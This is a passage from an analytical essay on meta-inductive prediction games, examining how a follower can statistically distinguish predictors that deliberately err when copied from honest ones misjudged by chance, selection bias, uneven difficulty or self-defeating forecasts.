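points compared with what the predictor's overall rate would have led it to expect.

In the 200-round example, a success rate of 0.70 over the 80 followed rounds would have given 56 right forecasts. The follower got 40, so it lost 16 points, or 0.20 per followed round. If a predictor with the same overall rate and number of followed rounds stayed within a threshold of 0.10, it must have been right in at least 48 of those rounds, so the follower can't have lost more than 8 points. This limit holds whatever the predictor's private reasons, even if it did everything it could to mislead the follower without getting caught.

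The bound follows from the definition and needs no assumptions about the events or the predictors, which suits Schurz's aim of finding strategies that work in every possible world. A follower can also use the bound to choose the threshold ε. If it can tolerate losing 0.05 points per followed round, it should set ε to 0.05, though it will then have to wait longer for reliable labels.

The bound covers only past rounds, so a predictor with a gap just below ε may still err in the next one. That round can add at most one point to the follower's loss. If the follower tests every predictor after every round, its loss from a deceiver that has passed the minimum is therefore at most ε × m + 1 points when the deceiver crosses the threshold. Before the minimum, the follower can lose up to one point per followed round.

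Comparing with the predictor's own overall rate is a weakness, though, because a deceiver's errors as the favourite lower that rate too. In the case with 180 followed rounds, the follower lost only 0.03 points per followed round by this standard, but 0.33 compared with the predictor's success when nobody was copying it. In the extreme case, the predictor is always the favourite, so its gap is zero. Suppose its rivals are right half the time and it could be right every time, but it limits itself to 60%. It keeps the lead throughout, and the follower misses 40 points in every 100 rounds.

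This predictor has the same record as an honest one that is right 60% of the time and can do no better. Whether it counts as a deceiver is debatable. The follower still does better by copying it than by copying anyone else, so a strategist concerned only with regret has no reason to object. But someone who thinks deliberately withholding the right answer is deception will say the definition misses a clear case.

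### Unequal stakes and predictors without a followed record

The bound counts every round equally, so a deceiver can exploit it when some rounds have higher stakes than others. Suppose the follower copies a predictor in 100 of 200 rounds. Five of the followed rounds have a stake of 1,000 and the other 95 have a stake of 1, and the same is true of the rounds not followed. When followed, the predictor is right in all 95 minor rounds and wrong in all five major ones. When not followed, it makes one mistake, in a minor round. Its success rate is 0.97 overall and 0.95 when followed. The gap of 0.02 looks harmless, but the follower has won only 95 out of a possible 5,095.

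Weighting each round by its stake reveals the problem, because the predictor then has a success rate of 0.51 overall but only 0.02 when followed, a gap of 0.49. Thorn and Schurz show how stakes could be included in the score from the start. In their "action games", players choose actions whose payoffs may change from round to round, and the score depends on how the chosen action's payoff compares with the best available. A follower that computes the gap from these scores can bound its loss in terms of the payoffs it cares about.

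This requires the follower to know the stakes, at least afterwards. A patient might learn only years later which of a doctor's prognoses mattered most. It also makes the record noisier, because ten of the 200 rounds in the example almost entirely determine the result. The five major rounds in which the follower followed the prediction are far too few to rule out bad luck, so a follower that wants reliable labels may have to accept several more serious mistakes first.

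A long memory makes the problem worse, because a predictor with a good record could save its 149 unpunished errors for when they do the most damage.

A predictor's success rate when followed is undefined if it has never been the favourite, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Such a predictor may have been right in all 300 of its forecasts and still deceive the follower once it is copied. The follower has to treat these predictors as honest, because it would never copy anyone if it treated them all as deceivers. The bound then doesn't apply to them until they have been followed for the minimum number of rounds. A predictor whose record never becomes good enough to make it the favourite is harmless, but one that does well while nobody follows it can be dangerous.

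If another follower has already copied the predictor in 50 rounds, the newcomer can look up the predictor's results in those rounds. This helps only if the predictor treats all its followers alike. A predictor that targets one follower can be honest with the others and build an excellent record as the favourite.

New predictors raise the same difficulty. Schurz extends his weighted strategy to games that predictors can join late, and credits each newcomer with the follower's own success rate for the rounds it missed. He does this because the earlier rounds may have been harder than the later ones, which would make it unfair to compare a newcomer's few rounds with the others' full records. The credit gives the newcomer an overall success rate, but can't show how it behaves when followed.

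A deceiver that can return under a new name therefore gets a clean record each time. Suppose the follower must follow a predictor for at least 20 rounds before labelling it, and no honest predictor has a better record than the newcomers. If a new deceiver becomes the favourite whenever the follower labels the previous one, the follower is wrong in every round even though it labels each deceiver correctly.

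## Honest predictors that the record marks as deceivers

A predictor can be labeled a deceiver even if it never reacts to the follower. Suppose A always forecasts 1, B always forecasts 0, and the events alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The follower uses imitate-the-best, with ties going to A. The number after each forecast is its score.

| Round | Totals before the round (A, B) | Favourite | A | B | Event | Follower's score |
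|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | 1 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | B | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | A | 1 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | B | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 | 0 |

Two deceivers that are wrong when the follower copies them and right when it doesn't have the same record. On these events, a deceiving A has to forecast 1 in round 1 to be wrong and 1 in round 2 to be right. The same holds for every later pair of rounds, so it always forecasts 1, while a deceiving B always forecasts 0. In both games, after any even number of rounds, A and B each have a success rate of 1/2, a success when followed of 0 and a gap of 1/2.

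A test that uses only the record therefore has to classify both pairs the same way. This applies to any such test, not just the gap, because the order of the results, the stakes and the exact forecasts are identical too. If the test labels the deceivers correctly, it also mislabels two predictors that would have made the same forecasts with nobody watching.

The constant predictors don't count as deceivers even on a looser standard that doesn't require intent. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, note that the traditional analysis, on which a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, leaves out much deception among animals. Fireflies and butterflies, for example, have evolved to mislead predators or prey, which some researchers call functional deception. But nobody designed the rule "always forecast 1" to mislead a follower, and no process of selection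 favoured it because it misleads.

The two pairs match only because the tides happen to coincide with the follower's switching. If event 3 is 1 instead of 0, the constant A is right in round 3, whereas a deceiving A would have forecast 0. Suppose the alternation then resumes with 0, 1, 0, 1. From round 3 onwards the constant A is always ahead or level, so the follower copies it in every round and is right half the time. After 100 rounds A's success rate is 0.50 and its success rate when followed is 49/99, a gap of only 0.005.

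A follower who only wants good forecasts may not care which pair they face, because imitate-the-best scores zero against both. Schurz (2023) notes in *In Search for Optimal Methods* that the guarantee for his weighted strategy holds both against deceivers and when the lead keeps changing for other reasons.

This is a good reply if the follower uses the same strategy whatever the cause. But a follower who knows the cause can sometimes do better with much less effort. Against the constant pair, it only needs to stick with its favourite slightly more.

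### How the label changes with the follower

Suppose the follower drops its favourite only when a rival's success rate is higher by more than 0.1. It starts with A, which is wrong in round 1, and switches to B. B is wrong in round 2 and the totals are level again, but the follower stays with B. B is right in round 3 and never falls behind after that, so the follower does not switch back.

| After 100 rounds | Imitate-the-best | Margin of 0.1 |
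|---|---|---|
| Follower's success rate | 0 | 0.49 |
| Rounds copying A | 50 | 1 |
| A's gap | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rounds copying B | 50 | 99 |
| B's success when followed | 0 | 0.495 |
| B's gap | 0.50 | 0.005 |

B loses its label, although it has made the same forecasts about the same events. A's gap is still 0.50, but it comes from a single followed round, so any sensible minimum number of followed rounds would prevent a label.

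Any margin between 0 and 1 has the same effect, because the follower benefits from keeping its favourite when the totals are level. Changing the tie-breaking order alone also removes the labels. If ties go to B instead of A, plain imitate-the-best copies B in every round, is right half the time and labels nobody a deceiver. Whether B counts as a deceiver can therefore depend on the tie-breaking rule, which has nothing to do with B.

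A margin doesn't help against real deceivers, which are still wrong whenever the follower copies them. So two pairs that look identical to one follower can look very different to another, and comparing the records of several followers helps.

However, no follower that must forecast 0 or 1 is safe from honest predictors that look like deceivers in some game. As in Cover's construction, each event may be the opposite of its forecast, and if it copies one of two constant predictors at a time, they then have the record of a deceiving pair. For the follower with a margin of 0.1, the events would have to run

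0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …

and continue in gradually longer runs as the margin comes to equal more points. Tides don't behave like this. Unless the events respond to the follower, a sequence that happens to fit its private switching rule is much less likely than simple alternation. A predictor that earns the label from several followers with different rules therefore deserves more suspicion than one that earns it from a single follower.

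### Short records

Chance can also produce a gap, especially if a predictor's luck determines when the follower copies it. Suppose a predictor chooses its forecasts by tossing a fair coin, so it has a 1/2 chance of being right in each round. A follower copies it only in rounds directly after a correct forecast. Over three rounds, the predictor's success rate when followed averages 5/12, although one would expect 1/2.

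The table lists the eight equally likely records, with R for a right forecast and W for a wrong one.

| Results | Followed in round | Success when followed | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W W W | none | – | 0 | – |
| W W R | none | – | 1/3 | – |
| W R W | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| R W W | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| W R R | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| R W R | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| R R W | 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
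| R R R | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The follower copies the predictor at least once in six of the eight cases. The average success when followed in those six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12. The average overall success rate in the same six cases is 11/18, which is above 1/2 because the predictor needs an early success to be followed at all. The average gap is therefore 7/36, or about 0.19, even though the predictor only tosses a coin. With a threshold of 0.10 and no minimum number of followed rounds, the predictor would be labeled a deceiver in four of the six cases.

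The figure of 5/12 comes from Miller and Sanjurjo's *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2018), which is about coins and basketball. To apply it to a follower's record, we only need to replace heads with right forecasts. Miller and Sanjurjo prove that the average is too low whenever the chance of success is between 0 and 1, the record has at least three rounds, and the selected rounds are those that follow a streak of a fixed length at least two rounds shorter than the record.

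To see why, suppose the predictor was right in 5 of 10 rounds, in random order. Each followed round comes after a round with a right forecast, which leaves 4 right forecasts among the other 9 rounds. The expected success rate when followed is therefore 4/9, or about 0.44, compared with 0.50 overall. With 50 right forecasts in 100 rounds, the expected rate is 49/99, so the difference almost disappears.

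The bias is larger and persists over more rounds if the follower waits for a longer streak. A cautious follower might copy a predictor only after five right forecasts in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that, for a fair coin and a record of 100 rounds, the expected success rate after such streaks is about 0.35. A coin-tossing predictor would therefore seem to get much worse as soon as the follower began to trust it.

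Experienced researchers have made this mistake. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested whether basketball players are more likely to score after several hits in a row, and concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion. They had expected a player with a constant chance of scoring to do equally well after a streak. But such a player's measured success after a streak should be lower, so players who did equally well were showing some streakiness. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias and found significant evidence of a hot hand in the data. The same bias that hid a real effect in basketball can create the appearance of one in a prediction game.

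The simplest way to repair the calculation is to pool rounds instead of averaging rates. Across the table, the follower copies the predictor in 8 rounds and is right in 4 of them, which is exactly half. Averaging the rates introduces a bias because a record with one followed round counts as much as a record with two. A follower who has several records of the same predictor, perhaps from several games, should therefore add up the followed rounds and the correct forecasts across all the records before dividing. Some bias remains when the number of records is limited, but it shrinks as more are added.

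Another repair is to stop after a fixed number of followed rounds instead of a fixed number of rounds. Miller and Sanjurjo note that the measured rate is unbiased if one continues until there are exactly, say, 20 rounds after a success. A follower could therefore wait until it has followed a predictor 20 times, then calculate that predictor's success when followed. This works less well for a follower that uses imitate-the-best, because a predictor that is unlucky early on may lose the lead and never reach 20. The predictors that do reach 20 are then luckier than average.

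A third method uses no forecast twice. If a right forecast in one round leads the follower to copy the predictor in the next, the result of that next round counts, but it can't also be used to select the round after it. In the records R R W and R R R, only round 2 counts. The six rates become 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their average is 1/2.

These methods correct the success rate in followed rounds but not the overall rate, which is still too high in the selected records. If the follower knows the predictor's true chance p of being right, it can avoid both problems by adding up (score − p) over the followed rounds. For an honest predictor with a constant chance of success, the expected total is zero under any rule for choosing rounds, provided the follower chooses each round before seeing the event. For the six records above, the totals are −1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 0 and 1, which add up to zero.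 In practice p is seldom known, but an estimate may be good enough if the predictor has a long record from before the follower joined.

Real forecasters can also exploit this kind of bias. Miller and Sanjurjo describe someone who forecasts daily share price movements and can choose when to forecast. If the movements are like coin tosses, she can still expect a success rate above 1/2 over three months by waiting for a streak and then forecasting a reversal. Players in a prediction game can't do this because they forecast in every round, but a follower should be careful with a record that has gaps.

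The follower has a reason to care why the forecasts failed, because a predictor that reacts to being followed will keep failing, while one that was only unlucky is as likely as ever to be right in the next round. A follower loses nothing by avoiding a coin-tosser. But the same bias affects a predictor that is right 80% of the time. If the follower copies it after each success, its success rate when followed averages only 0.73 over three rounds. A follower that drops the predictor on the basis of this figure gives up good forecasts because of an arithmetical error.

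### Rounds of uneven difficulty

Even a long record can mislead if the follower copies a predictor mainly in hard rounds. Suppose a predictor is right in 90% of easy rounds and 50% of hard ones, whether or not anyone copies it. The table gives the expected numbers, unrounded, for a 200-round game.

| | Hard rounds | Right | Easy rounds | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 64 | 32 | 16 | 14.4 | 0.58 |
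| Not followed | 24 | 12 | 96 | 86.4 | 0.82 |
| All rounds | 88 | 44 | 112 | 100.8 | 0.724 |

The gap is 0.724 − 0.58, or about 0.14, so this predictor counts as a deceiver under a threshold of 0.10. It would still count as one in a longer game with the same proportions, because the gap would be the same.

An honest predictor can easily be wrong more often when it is consulted. If a family doctor handles routine cases alone and asks a specialist mainly about puzzling ones, the specialist will be wrong more often on the cases the doctor brings. A follower that uses imitate-the-best could produce the same pattern if a rival predictor is nearly perfect on easy rounds and poor on hard ones. The rival's record improves relative to the honest predictor's during easy spells and worsens during hard ones, so the follower may switch to the honest predictor just as the rounds become hard.

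The repair is to compare like with like. In hard rounds the predictor is right half the time in both rows of the table, and in easy rounds it is right nine times out of ten in both. To get a single number, the follower can work out how many right forecasts the predictor would have made in the followed rounds at its rates from the other rounds:

64 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.9 = 46.4.

The predictor achieved exactly this, so there is no sign that it reacted. If it had been right in only 30% of the hard rounds when followed, it would have fallen short by 12.8, or 0.16 per followed round.

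The same adjustment can expose a deceiver whose gap is zero. Suppose the follower copies a predictor in 96 easy and 24 hard rounds, and doesn't copy it in 16 easy and 64 hard rounds. When not followed, the predictor is right in 90% of the easy rounds and 50% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. When followed, it deliberately lowers these rates to 65% and 30%, so it gets 62.4 + 7.2 = 69.6 right out of 120, which is also 58%. It errs more often in both kinds of round, but the follower doesn't notice because it copies the predictor mostly in easy rounds. At its normal rates the predictor would have been right 98.4 times, so the follower has lost 28.8 points.

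The follower needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the forecasts of the predictor it is testing. If it sorted the rounds afterwards as it liked, it could label every round with a mistake "hard" and explain away any gap. It could instead classify rounds by something it knows beforehand, such as the season or the type of illness, or by how well the other predictors did in the same round. The second method assumes that the other predictors aren't also reacting to the follower.

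Finer categories make the comparison fairer but leave fewer rounds in each. In the first example, the follower followed the prediction in only 16 easy rounds, and the success rate in them has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The follower may also not know about some sources of difficulty. For example, a weather forecaster may find certain winds hard to forecast, while the follower records only the season.

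In this case, a follower that only wants good forecasts should ignore both the predictor's motives and the gap. Suppose the best alternative is right in only 40% of hard rounds. If the follower avoids the labelled predictor in the 64 hard rounds, it can expect to lose 6.4 points. The follower needs to know which predictor does best in the rounds where it needs help, and it can't learn that by comparing the rounds where one predictor does well with those where it does badly.

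### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes a predictor fails when followed because acting on its forecast changes the event. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, but the inhabitants believe him and repent, so the city survives.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts each morning whether a bridge will be clear or jammed. If it forecasts a clear bridge, so many drivers choose the bridge that it jams, and if it forecasts a jam, they stay away. Without these drivers, the bridge would be clear on 80% of days. The app copies its forecast from one of two predictors. A is a traffic model whose forecast is always correct for the bridge without the app's drivers. B is a pessimist who forecasts a jam every day.

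| | Bridge would be clear (80% of days) | Bridge would jam anyway (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| App copies A | A says clear, the bridge jams: A wrong, B right | A and B say jammed: both right |
| App copies B | drivers stay away, the bridge is clear: A right, B wrong | A and B say jammed: both right |

Both predictors ignore the app, yet each is right on every day when the app copies the other and on only 20% of the days when the app copies it. Under imitate-the-best, whichever predictor leads soon loses the lead, so the app copies each about half the time. Both end up with a success rate of about 0.6 and a gap of about 0.4, while the app is right on 20% of days.

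Thorn and Schurz call an environment "demonic" if the follower's choice of whom to imitate affects the next event. The bridge fits this description, even though nobody wants the app to fail. A single driver could copy A without this problem, because one more car doesn't cause a jam. Whether a predictor looks like a deceiver or an excellent guide can therefore depend on how large the follower is.

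Forecasts that other people act on are common in economics, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast that people believe can still come true. Their answer was that it often can, if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose the app now announces a degree of congestion x between 0 for clear and 1 for jammed, and that the drivers' response makes the actual congestion

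0.9 − 0.6x.

If the app announces 0, everybody takes the bridge, and congestion is 0.9. If it announces 0.9, many stay away, and congestion is 0.36. But if it announces 0.5625, congestion is 0.9 − 0.3375 = 0.5625, and the forecast is correct.

A correct forecast of this kind exists whenever both the forecast and the outcome lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Since the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

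The argument requires continuity. If the app can announce only "clear" or "jammed", it has no correct announcement on the 80% of days when the bridge would otherwise be clear. The argument can also fail with graded forecasts. If congestion is 0.9 for every announcement up to 0.5 and 0.2 for every higher one, no announcement is correct, and the error is always at least 0.3.

Economists disagree about how often the repair is available. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions of social events defeat themselves. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. More recently, *Revisiting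 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives simple and efficient procedures for producing valid forecasts of social events, whatever the feedback between forecast and outcome. Even when a correct forecast exists, the predictor has to find it, and for that it must know how people will react.

A must also take into account whether anyone will act on its forecast. If the app is going to copy the pessimist and announce 1, congestion will be 0.3, and A should forecast 0.3. If the app is going to copy A, A should forecast 0.5625. An honest predictor that allows for the drivers' reaction therefore changes its forecast when the app copies it, as a deceiver does. But its forecast is right in both cases, so its gap is zero and the extensional definition correctly does not count it as a deceiver.

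The follower can check for this problem by comparing A with predictors it isn't copying. Suppose a third predictor, C, knows as much about the bridge as A does. If A reacts to the app by deliberately giving the wrong forecast, C will still be right that day. If the app's drivers cause the jam, C will be wrong along with A, even though nobody was following C. So if unfollowed predictors of similar ability tend to fail in the same rounds as the favourite, a change in the event is a more likely explanation than deception by the favourite. The comparison is less useful if the other predictors are pessimists like B, who are right for the wrong reason.

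The reply that causes don't matter is least convincing here. If the app labels A a deceiver and turns to C, it will send its drivers to the bridge on the same days and be wrong again. It could label a hundred honest traffic models deceivers this way without improving its forecasts. To improve them, it has to change what it announces or how many drivers it sends.

A guarantee of low regret doesn't solve this either, because regret is calculated from the events that happened, and a different announcement would have led to different events, some easier to forecast. A weighted follower could therefore have almost no regret and still cause a traffic jam every morning.

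### Testing many predictors at once

A test that rarely labels an honest predictor a deceiver will still do so eventually if the follower applies it to enough of them. Suppose 20 honest predictors each have a 0.7 chance of being right in any given round. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the follower copies each of them in 50 rounds, chosen without regard to their results. Each predictor's gap then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so each has roughly a 6% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.10. Among the 20, the follower can expect slightly more than one false label, and the chance of at least one is about 70%.

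The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. If the follower wants at most a 5% chance of any false label, it can allow each of the 20 predictors a 0.25% chance of being falsely labeled. With 50 followed rounds each, this means raising the threshold to about 0.18. To keep the threshold at 0.10, the follower must copy each predictor in about 160 rounds, or 3,200 rounds altogether. With 200 predictors, it would need only about 250 followed rounds for each, but the total would rise to about 50,000.

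If a follower repeats the test after every round, an honest predictor is more likely to be labeled a deceiver by chance. If labels are permanent, one unlucky stretch is enough, and most false labels will come soon after the minimum number of followed rounds, when the gap is still unstable. To reduce this risk, the follower could test each predictor only after 50, 100, 200 and 400 followed rounds, and also divide the acceptable risk among the four tests. It might then detect a real deceiver somewhat later.

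Having many predictors also affects the baseline, because imitate-the-best picks whichever has been luckiest. Among 50 predictors who toss coins, we should expect about one to be right in at least 15 of the first 20 rounds. If the follower copies that predictor for the next 20 rounds, the predictor will be right in about 10 of them, because it is still tossing a coin. Its overall success rate is then 25/40, or 0.625, while its success rate when followed is 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.125. The follower could guard against this by leaving out the rounds that gave the predictor its lead, and comparing the followed rounds only with later rounds in which the follower copied another predictor.

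A follower who only wants good forecasts can tolerate some false labels. If all 20 predictors are right 70% of the time, losing one does no harm, because the other 19 are just as good. But if the best predictor is right 80% of the time and the next best 70%, falsely labeling the best one loses the follower about 100 points in every 1,000 rounds for as long as the label lasts. The higher threshold of 0.18 makes this less likely, but it also misses a deceiver with a gap of 0.15. A follower who copied that predictor for 1,000 rounds would score 150 points fewer than its overall rate suggests.

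## Testing a predictor by varying who is followed

A follower that uses imitate-the-best picks its favourite by past scores, so its choices can line up by accident with a pattern in the events or a spell of hard rounds. It can break this link by drawing its favourite at random before each of a number of test rounds and showing the predictors the result before they forecast. It then compares each predictor's success rate in the test rounds when that predictor was the favourite with its rate in the other test rounds.

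Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, analysed a similar experiment at AHL Partners, a London hedge fund. The fund randomly assigned orders to human traders or computer algorithms to compare the costs of execution. Their method works even for a single subject over many rounds. This suits the follower, which has only one copy of each predictor and can't both follow and ignore it in the same round.

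### Observing a cause and setting it

The random draw matters because observing a variable is different from setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. The barometer's reading and a storm both depend on air pressure, so a low reading is a sign of a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. On the interventionist account of causation that philosopher James Woodward developed in 2003, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change to the first that can affect the second only through the first.

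Here the question is whether being the favourite causes a predictor to fail. An ordinary switch under imitate-the-best isn't an intervention, because it depends on earlier results, which may be related to the next one. A random draw qualifies if it meets Woodward's four conditions:

- The draw alone must determine who the favourite is, so the follower can't draw again when it dislikes the result.
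- The draw must not affect the score by another route. A follower that sent its favourite extra data would break this condition.
- Nothing else that affects the score may influence the draw. This rules out turning to a specialist whenever a case looks hard.
- The draw must leave the other causes of the score, such as the difficulty of the round, as they were.

The predictors have to see the draw, although medical trials often hide who gets the treatment. Deceivers can work out from public scores whom an imitate-the-best follower will copy. If the follower drew in secret, the deceivers would keep reacting to whoever they expected it to copy. Their success wouldn't depend on the draw, so the test wouldn't detect their deception.

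Secrecy is useful for a different purpose, which is to keep a follower's choice independent of the event. Schurz proves a guarantee for a follower that randomizes its forecasts, but only if this independence holds. He calls it a strong disadvantage that this condition excludes deceptive scenarios.

### How many rounds the test takes

Suppose the test lasts ten rounds, and the follower copies a certain predictor in five of them, chosen at random. A full deceiver is right in none of those five rounds and in all of the other five.

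If being followed made no difference, the predictor would have been right in the same five rounds and wrong in the same five whichever rounds the follower drew. There are 252 ways to draw five rounds out of ten, and only one picks exactly the five wrong forecasts. The chance of this split is therefore 1 in 252, or 0.4%.

Ronald Fisher used the same reasoning in a 1935 book, where he described testing a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. With four cups of each kind, she had a 1 in 70 chance of sorting all eight correctly by guessing.

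In ten rounds, only a perfect split is convincing. Suppose the predictor is right in 1 of the 5 followed rounds and 4 of the others. Of the 252 possible draws, 26 would have put at most one correct prediction in the followed rounds, a chance of about 10%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold.

Bojinov and Shephard call such a test exact because its probabilities come from the draw alone, whether the events alternate, drift or follow no law.

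A deceiver that only lowers its success a little takes much longer to detect. Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time when nobody follows it and 50% of the time when followed. The follower wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test), and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard approximation for the number of rounds in each group is

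[1.96 √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, and 0.6 is the average of the two success rates. The test takes 186 rounds in all. If the predictor were right 60% of the time when followed, the follower would need nearly four times as many, about 712 rounds, with 356 in each group. Unlike the exact test, this calculation assumes that the results of different rounds are independent.

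### False accusations that the draw prevents

The predictor that always forecasts 1 while the events alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 had the same record under imitate-the-best as a real deceiver. A follower can tell them apart by following the predictor in five of ten test rounds, drawn at random. A full deceiver gets 0 of 5 when followed, whatever the draw. The constant predictor is always right in the five even rounds, so it gets 0 of 5 when followed only if the follower draws the five odd rounds, which has a chance of 1 in 252.

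The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with two systems of equations that imply the same observed correlations but different results under an intervention.

A random draw also removes the systematic effect of uneven difficulty. The honest predictor that was right in 90% of easy rounds and 50% of hard ones looked like a deceiver because the follower copied it mainly in hard rounds. With a random draw, the followed rounds and the others contain the same share of hard rounds on average, so the predictor's expected success rate is 0.724 in both.

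In a short test, the followed rounds can still be harder or easier than the rest by chance. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* makes this point about clinical trials, following the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. With ten hard rounds and ten easy ones, there is about a 9% chance that at least seven of the ten followed rounds are hard. With exactly seven, the honest predictor's expected success rate is 0.62 when followed and 0.78 otherwise. The exact test already allows for this imbalance, but if the follower can tell hard rounds from easy ones in advance, it can prevent the imbalance by randomly choosing five of each to follow.

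Because the draw doesn't depend on the previous result, it also removes the bias from copying a predictor only after its successes. It doesn't reduce the risk of false alarms from testing many predictors, though.

### Failures that being followed does cause

Some honest predictors fail the test because following them makes their predictions wrong. In the bridge example, the traffic model is right on only 20% of the days when the app copies it, because the app's drivers then cause jams. This remains true if the app chooses at random each morning which predictor to copy. The follower would correctly conclude that copying the model causes its errors, but the model makes the same forecasts whether or not it is copied.

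*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as an intervention, because the model's forecasts can change the outcomes. The app's draw therefore changes both the information the predictor has about its position and what the drivers do.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split the loss of a newly deployed model into its loss under current conditions and the change in its loss due to the conditions it creates. For a predictor with a fixed rule, the test measures the second part, which is the predictor's loss when followed minus its loss when the follower copies someone else. The traffic model's average loss is 0 when the app copies the pessimist and 0.8 when it copies the traffic model, so the whole difference comes from the drivers.

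This effect can also hide a deceiver. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of video platforms, which prominently display the videos they predict a visitor will like, making the visitor more likely to watch them. Suppose that being followed would raise a predictor's success rate from 0.7 to 0.9 in this way, but the predictor deliberately gives up the extra 0.2. Its success rate would then be 0.7 whether or not it was followed, so the test would show no difference.

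A follower could separate the two causes by randomly choosing whether to tell a predictor that it is the favourite and, independently, whether to copy it. The table gives the success rates of the honest traffic model and of a weather forecaster that deliberately errs whenever it believes it is the favourite.

| | Told and copied | Told but not copied | Copied but not told | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
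| Traffic model | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Deceiving weather forecaster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The follower has to lie to the predictors in about half of the rounds. The predictors can detect this by comparing what the follower told them with the forecast it then makes, and a deceiver that notices will stop reacting to the announcements. The design also can't distinguish a deceiver from an honest expert who gets nervous when people rely on him.

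It may be easier to ask for conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of an epidemic. If a forecast of many infections leads the authorities to take measures that prevent them, the forecast will be wrong. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without the measures and few with them. The paper calls a quantity forecast-invariant if its distribution doesn't depend on the forecast. Here, the number of infections is forecast-invariant once we condition on the measures taken.

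The traffic model could similarly forecast a clear bridge if the app's drivers stay away and a jam if they come. If it still did worse when followed, the drivers' reaction could not explain the difference. However, only the forecast for what actually happened gets a score, so a deceiver could forecast anything for the alternative.

### What the test costs

During the test, the follower sometimes has to copy a predictor that it would not have chosen. If it could have copied one that is right 70% of the time, it loses about 0.2 × 93, or 19 points, by testing the partial deceiver. It would lose 200 points by copying that deceiver for 1,000 rounds.

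Testing ten predictors together takes more rounds and loses the follower more points. If each predictor has an equal chance of being followed in every round, about 50 followed rounds per predictor give the same power, because each has nine times as many rounds without a follower for comparison, but the test still takes 500 rounds in total. If the ten are right 55% of the time on average when followed, the follower loses about 75 points.

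The follower can reduce this loss by giving the current leader a better chance in the draw. The method of Bojinov and Shephard allows any probability strictly between 0 and 1, even one that depends on past results, as long as the experimenter knows it. In each round the follower either copies a given predictor or doesn't, and it divides that predictor's score by the probability of the choice it made. It then adds up the results separately for the rounds in which it copied the predictor and the rounds in which it didn't, and divides both sums by the total number of rounds.

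In the earlier example of the constant predictor on alternating events, suppose the follower copies the current leader with probability 0.9 and the other predictor with probability 0.1. The constant predictor leads in exactly the rounds it gets wrong. Without the correction, it is right in about 10% of followed rounds and 90% of the others, which looks like deception. With the correction, each right forecast counts ten times in a followed round and 1/0.9 times in an unfollowed one, and both averages come to about 1/2. The follower needs nearly three times as many rounds as with a fair coin to reach the same precision, but it can run the test during ordinary play.

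### Conclusions limited to the circumstances tested

A predictor that passes the test may still deceive the follower under other conditions. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that random assignment makes a comparison fair, but that applying the result to other patients requires assuming that the effect carries over. In *Randomised trials in context*, Cartwright's view is that a successful trial gives good evidence that the treatment helped some participants, but that a claim about anyone else needs further evidence. A follower that tests only in low-stakes rounds, to save points, will learn little about a predictor that errs only when the stakes are high.

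The predictor may also react to earlier rounds, which statisticians call a carryover effect. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) allows for this in an experiment where a company decides each day whether to send a customer an alert, because the customer's behaviour may depend on all the alerts so far.

Suppose a deceiver errs in every round after one in which the follower copied it, and is right otherwise. If a fair coin decides each round whether the follower copies it, the deceiver will be right about half the time both when it is copied and when it is not, so comparing those two success rates reveals no difference. But a follower that copied it steadily would be wrong in every round after the first. To detect this, the follower has to sort the rounds by whether it copied the predictor in the previous round. The success rate is then 0 in rounds after it copied the predictor and 1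 in the others.

The follower can look for longer delays in the same way, but over ten rounds it sees the results of only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of copying and not copying a predictor.

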